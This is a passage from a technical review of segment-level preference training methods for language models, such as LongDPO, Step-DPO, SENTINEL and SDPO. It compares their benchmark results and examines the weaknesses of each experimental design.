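Ping and colleagues also tested the loss separately by training on the same data with ordinary DPO and with the segment-wise loss. They used LongGenBench, which checks whether models complete all the assigned parts of very long texts and follow instructions. The segment-wise loss did slightly better on all 12 scores, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned the passage pairs into complete responses for the ordinary DPO run, so the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the loss.

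Training on separate passages with LongDPO did not lower GPT-4o's coherence scores for texts of over 4,000 words. The Llama model scored 84.48 before preference training, 77.08 after whole-response DPO and 85.42 after LongDPO, while all three versions of Qwen scored 83.33. The trained models' scores fall on steps of about 2.1 points, which suggests a test of only a dozen texts, each rated on a five-point scale. If so, the 8-point gap between the two trained Llama models could come from four texts that each differed by one mark.

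Whole-response DPO also seems to damage Qwen's general knowledge. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, drops from 74.16% to 63.67%, while LongDPO keeps it at 74.25%. However, the Llama model's MMLU score after LongDPO is also 63.67%, so the number could be a copying mistake. Human evaluators preferred LongDPO's texts to the starting models' texts in 62% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, but they didn't compare LongDPO with whole-response DPO.

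### The first wrong step of a solution

In mathematics, a program can check whether the answer is right, which takes the place of judging how good a passage is. Step-DPO branches at the first wrong step of a failed solution and accepts a replacement step only if its continuation reaches the right answer.

Each step is scored by the final answer it leads to. The drawbacks are that the model must finish every continuation and that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lai and colleagues therefore use people or GPT-4 to filter out chosen steps that are themselves wrong.

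They compared Step-DPO with whole-response DPO on MATH, a test of 5,000 problems.

| Accuracy on MATH | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| Whole-response DPO, 5,000 pairs | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | 55.8% | 64.1% |
| Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs | 55.8% | 64.7% |

Step-DPO leads DPO by 0.8 points with the small model and 1.6 with the large one. With 5,000 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the small model's lead is weak evidence of an improvement. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more because they have more untapped ability. A large model may also find correct continuations for harder problems, so that its pairs cover more of the mistakes that matter.

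Later work criticised how little of each solution Step-DPO uses. A failed solution yields one pair, and a successful one yields none. *Full-Step-DPO* objects that Step-DPO ignores all the other steps and relies on people or GPT-4 to find the error. *CPL* (2024) argues that first-error pairs explore too few of the possible lines of reasoning, and it gives more weight to pairs whose two steps differ more in expected outcome. A third variant, Step-Controlled DPO, creates errors at specified steps, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, so it doesn't depend on the model making them by chance.

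A 2025 successor, *GPO* (2025), concentrates training on critical steps and supplies a theoretical result about step pairs. Suppose the reference model writes both the prefix and the two candidate steps, and the preferred step is the one with the higher *advantage*. The advantage A of a step is the expected final result after that step minus the average expected result from the same prefix. Training on these pairs with DPO then has the same optimum as the following objective:

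$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x, y_{<i};\, y_i)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This objective trains a model to imitate the reference model's own steps, with more weight on the promising ones. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 40% of the time from some prefix. A step that raises this to 70% has an advantage of 0.3, and one that lowers it to 10% has an advantage of −0.3. With β = 0.1, the good step gets a weight of about 20 and the bad one a weight of about 0.05.

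The theorem confirms that a local loss, which compares single segments, takes later segments into account if the scorer does. The theorem covers an idealised version of the method, but the practical version also did better than ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points.

Estimating an advantage takes a lot of sampling. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* labels each step in its version of Step-DPO using at least eight completions, so a ten-step solution needs at least 80. Subtitles and long documents have no final answer to check, so developers would also need a judge to score every completion.

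### Sentences in image descriptions

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. Peng and colleagues found that these hallucinations become more common as a description gets longer, and that removing them from the second sentence makes them less likely in later ones. Errors mostly don't compound this way in subtitle translation, because the translator gets a new source line each time.

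SENTINEL builds its pairs one sentence at a time. The model writes several versions of the next sentence, and a parser extracts the objects that each version mentions. Two object detectors then look for those objects in the image. A sentence counts as hallucinated if both detectors fail to find an object it mentions, and as clean if both find every object. The method ignores objects on which the detectors disagree.

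The rejected sentence is hallucinated, and the chosen one is clean and mentions at least one object already in the description, which keeps the text connected. The program adds a clean sentence to the prefix and continues. The loss is ordinary DPO with the prefix added to the prompt, so it is the same as SSPO's loss for one line.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a coarser method, scoring whole answers by the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image. An answer with one invented object in ten can then be preferred to one with three in ten, and DPO would make its invented object more likely along with the rest of the answer. Sentence pairs avoid this because the chosen sentence has no detected hallucination.

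Peng and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter version. HSA-DPO is a rival method, and the whole-response run uses ordinary DPO on that method's training data.

| Training | Descriptions with hallucinations (Object HalBench) | Share of objects hallucinated (AMBER) | General ability (MM-Vet, higher is better) |
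|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 6.9% | 36.0 |
| Whole-response DPO | 6.7% | 2.8% | 35.0 |
| HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 2.1% | 33.7 |
| SENTINEL | 3.3% | 2.7% | 36.2 |

SENTINEL has the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench and doesn't reduce general ability. But whole-response DPO achieves 92% of SENTINEL's reduction and nearly matches it on AMBER. The two methods used different training data, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the smaller segments. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects, and the main results don't measure how much of the image the descriptions cover.

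In the same work, Peng and colleagues ran a test that neither subtitle paper includes, changing only which sentence the program adds to the shared prefix. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Sentence added to the prefix | Descriptions with hallucinations (Object HalBench) | Share of objects hallucinated (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 52.7% | 8.4% |
| A clean sentence | 4.3% | 2.9% |
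| The model's own most probable sentence | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| A hallucinated sentence | 14.3% | 3.9% |

Clean prefixes work best, and using the model's own unfiltered text doubles the hallucination rate on Object HalBench. This is the opposite of what one would expect from exposure bias, and of what Cui and colleagues found when they mixed random candidates into ALPO's prefixes. In image description, an invented object makes further inventions likely, so preventing the first one matters most, and a model that rarely invents an object will rarely have to continue from one. In subtitle translation, a flat line is a weakness rather than a false statement, and the model will still produce some flat lines after training. Mixing weaker segments into the prefix therefore seems more suitable for differences in degree than for errors that make further errors likely.

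### Turns in a conversation

Kong and colleagues argue that a single segment can be too small. They train agents for SOTOPIA, the benchmark of role-played social situations on which Cui and colleagues also tested a simplified ALPO. In one of their examples, the agent plays a character who wants to persuade an acquaintance to go camping, but the acquaintance prefers the comforts of the city. The agent proposes a nearby campsite, gives in when the acquaintance suggests a hotel, and scores 2 out of 10 on its goal. In a better version, the agent accepts a day in the park and then suggests trying a single easy night of camping later. The acquaintance agrees, and the agent scores 6. This success depends on a concession, an offer and a follow-up, and no single turn contains all three.

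Comparing whole conversations also has problems. The rejected conversation contains many turns with nothing wrong in them. If the program samples the better conversation from the start, that conversation may have gone better only because the other character was more agreeable.

SDPO compares stretches of turns, a unit between single turns and whole conversations. In a weak conversation, GPT-4o finds a turn that mattered for the goal and could have gone better. The program restarts the conversation five times from just before that turn and keeps the best result if it beats the original. GPT-4o then selects the stretch of turns that made the difference, and the program pairs it with an equally long stretch of the original. Both stretches begin from the same history, but each later turn follows the earlier turns of its own stretch. The loss adds up all the turns inside one sigmoid, so SDPO is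 in effect a small whole-response comparison with a shared prefix.

Kong and colleagues varied the length of the stretches directly. The table gives the average goal score, from 0 to 10.

| Turns compared | Talking to itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| 1 rejected, 1 chosen (ordinary DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 rejected, 3 chosen | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 rejected, 5 chosen | 8.34 | 8.09 |
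| Equal stretches, length selected by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| All turns after the weak one | 8.19 | 7.97 |
| 1 rejected, 3 chosen | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 rejected, 5 chosen | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 rejected, 1 chosen | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 rejected, 3 chosen | collapsed | collapsed |

Comparing segments of three turns works clearly better than comparing single turns, and five turns work no better than three. Letting GPT-4o choose the segment length helps when the model talks to itself but hardly matters when GPT-4o is the partner. Comparing all turns after the weak one works less well, though still better than comparing a single turn.

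These results don't prove that a single turn is too small a unit. The single-turn version trains on one turn per conversation and the three-turn version on three, so the amount of training text grows with the size of the comparison. The single chosen turn also gets its label from the score of the entire conversation, much of which depends on later turns. Simplified ALPO avoids both problems by sampling and scoring candidates for each turn from the weak turn onwards. It reached 8.41 and 8.21 in the same two settings, about as good as SDPO with three turns. Comparing single turns may therefore work, as long as the method covers several of them and scores each one.

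In Kong and colleagues' derivation, the segments must have equal lengths because every turn's reward includes the same unknown constant, β log Z. These constants all cancel when each segment has three turns, but two remain if one segment has three turns and the other has five. The collapsed runs also have a simpler explanation. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every turn by 1. With three rejected turns and one chosen turn, the rejected total falls by 3 and the chosen total by only 1, so the loss improves even though the model has learned nothing about which turns are good. The loss can keep improving until the model no longer writes usable text. In the table, only the two settings with more rejected than chosen turns collapsed, which fits this explanation.

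The problem arises only in losses that sum over several segments inside one sigmoid. SSPO compares one line with one line, so the segment counts always match, though the two lines may have different numbers of tokens.

### Actions on a web page

For agents that fill in forms and click through websites, Verma recommends going back to the smallest unit, the single action. A checker marks each action in a recorded attempt as a pass or a fail. The program then groups actions from different attempts that share the same page address, fingerprint of the page's content, and goal. Within each group, it pairs passing actions with failing ones. For example, if the goal calls for high priority, setting the priority field to "High" is the chosen action and setting it to "Low" is the rejected one.

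This method needs no new sampling, because other attempts at the same page supply the alternatives. The shared page state replaces the shared prefix. That is reasonable when the page shows everything relevant, but two attempts could reach identical pages after different actions elsewhere, such as saving a file. The program also pairs every passing action with every failing one, so a page with five passes and four failures produces 20 pairs. Frequently visited pages could dominate the dataset unless a developer limits the pairs per page.

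Verma warns that pairing whole attempts lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, because most actions in a failed attempt are usually correct. The figure comes from work on another method, TGPO, rather than a test of this pipeline, so it supports only the general point that pairing whole attempts hurts performance.

The checker must recognise a bad action when it happens, which isn't always possible. For example, an agent may open the wrong customer's record and then perform ten correct actions on it. CausalFlow, described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, looks for the step that caused a failure by changing steps and observing the effect. It then pairs the faulty step with a validated correction. This resembles Step-DPO's use of continuations, except that the test is whether the task succeeds rather than whether the answer is correct.

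### Own attempts and borrowed corrections

Three of these projects tested having a stronger model write the chosen segments. In all three, the model in training learned more from segments it wrote itself, even though a stronger model could often write better ones.

| Method and measure | Own versions | Versions from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO: accuracy on MATH (higher is better) | 55.8% | 55.1% |
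| SENTINEL: descriptions with hallucinations (lower is better) | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| SDPO: goal score, talking to itself (higher is better) | 8.42 | 8.11 |

The differences are small, but all three are in the same direction. In the SDPO experiment, GPT-4-turbo's conversations scored higher than the agent's own but made worse training data. Lai and colleagues argue that a model gives another writer's wording such a low probability that it is hard to raise through training. Kong and colleagues found that the borrowed chosen stretches stayed much less probable than the rejected ones. A pair with two authors may also teach the model to recognise the authors' styles instead of better content.

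LongDPO avoids this problem by using its 70-billion-parameter judge only to write the critique. The original model rewrites the passage, so the result stays closer to its usual wording. This may be one reason why LongDPO's rewriting helped, while GPT-4's corrections in Step-DPO and SENTINEL did worse than the model's own attempts. Verma's pairs are borrowed from another model, since they come from recorded attempts by Claude and are used to train a Qwen model. The pipeline first applies supervised fine-tuning on Claude's attempts, which should reduce the mismatch.

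### Choosing the segment size

A segment must be long enough for the scorer to judge. Sentences suit SENTINEL because they name objects that a detector can look for, and reasoning steps suit Step-DPO because a reader can tell whether each one is correct. Half a sentence or half a step would often contain nothing to judge.

When a segment's value depends on what follows, a developer can lengthen the segment, as SDPO does, or keep it short and score its continuations, as the methods for mathematics do. Scoring continuations gives more precise information but requires extra sampling and a reliable final score. Longer segments take less work, but good and bad parts then share one label, as they do in whole-response pairs.

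In several of these experiments, coarse pairs did as well as fine ones or better:

- LongDPO without critiques gave Qwen almost exactly the same quality as whole-response DPO.
- Whole-response DPO matched the requested length better than full LongDPO for Qwen's texts of 500 to 4,000 words. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, it also scored higher on quality for texts of 500 to 2,000 words, at 92.72 against 90.53.
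- In SOTOPIA, a method called ETO that compares whole conversations beat single-turn DPO on five of six scores.

LongDPO's lead over whole-response DPO in matching the requested length was largest for texts of more than 4,000 words, at 7 points with Llama and 10 with Qwen. Its lead in quality was also largest for these texts with Qwen, at almost 7 points, but with Llama it was 4 points, compared with almost 6 for texts of 500 to 2,000 words. The longest texts have the most room for good and bad passages to mix, which may partly explain these gains, but the critiques also contributed.

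Ping and colleagues didn't vary the length of their passages, so their results don't show whether paragraphs would work better. Smaller units would give the judge less text to assess at once and produce more pairs from each document. They would also slow sampling, since a document of four passages with ten paragraphs each would need 40 consecutive rounds of writing and scoring instead of four.
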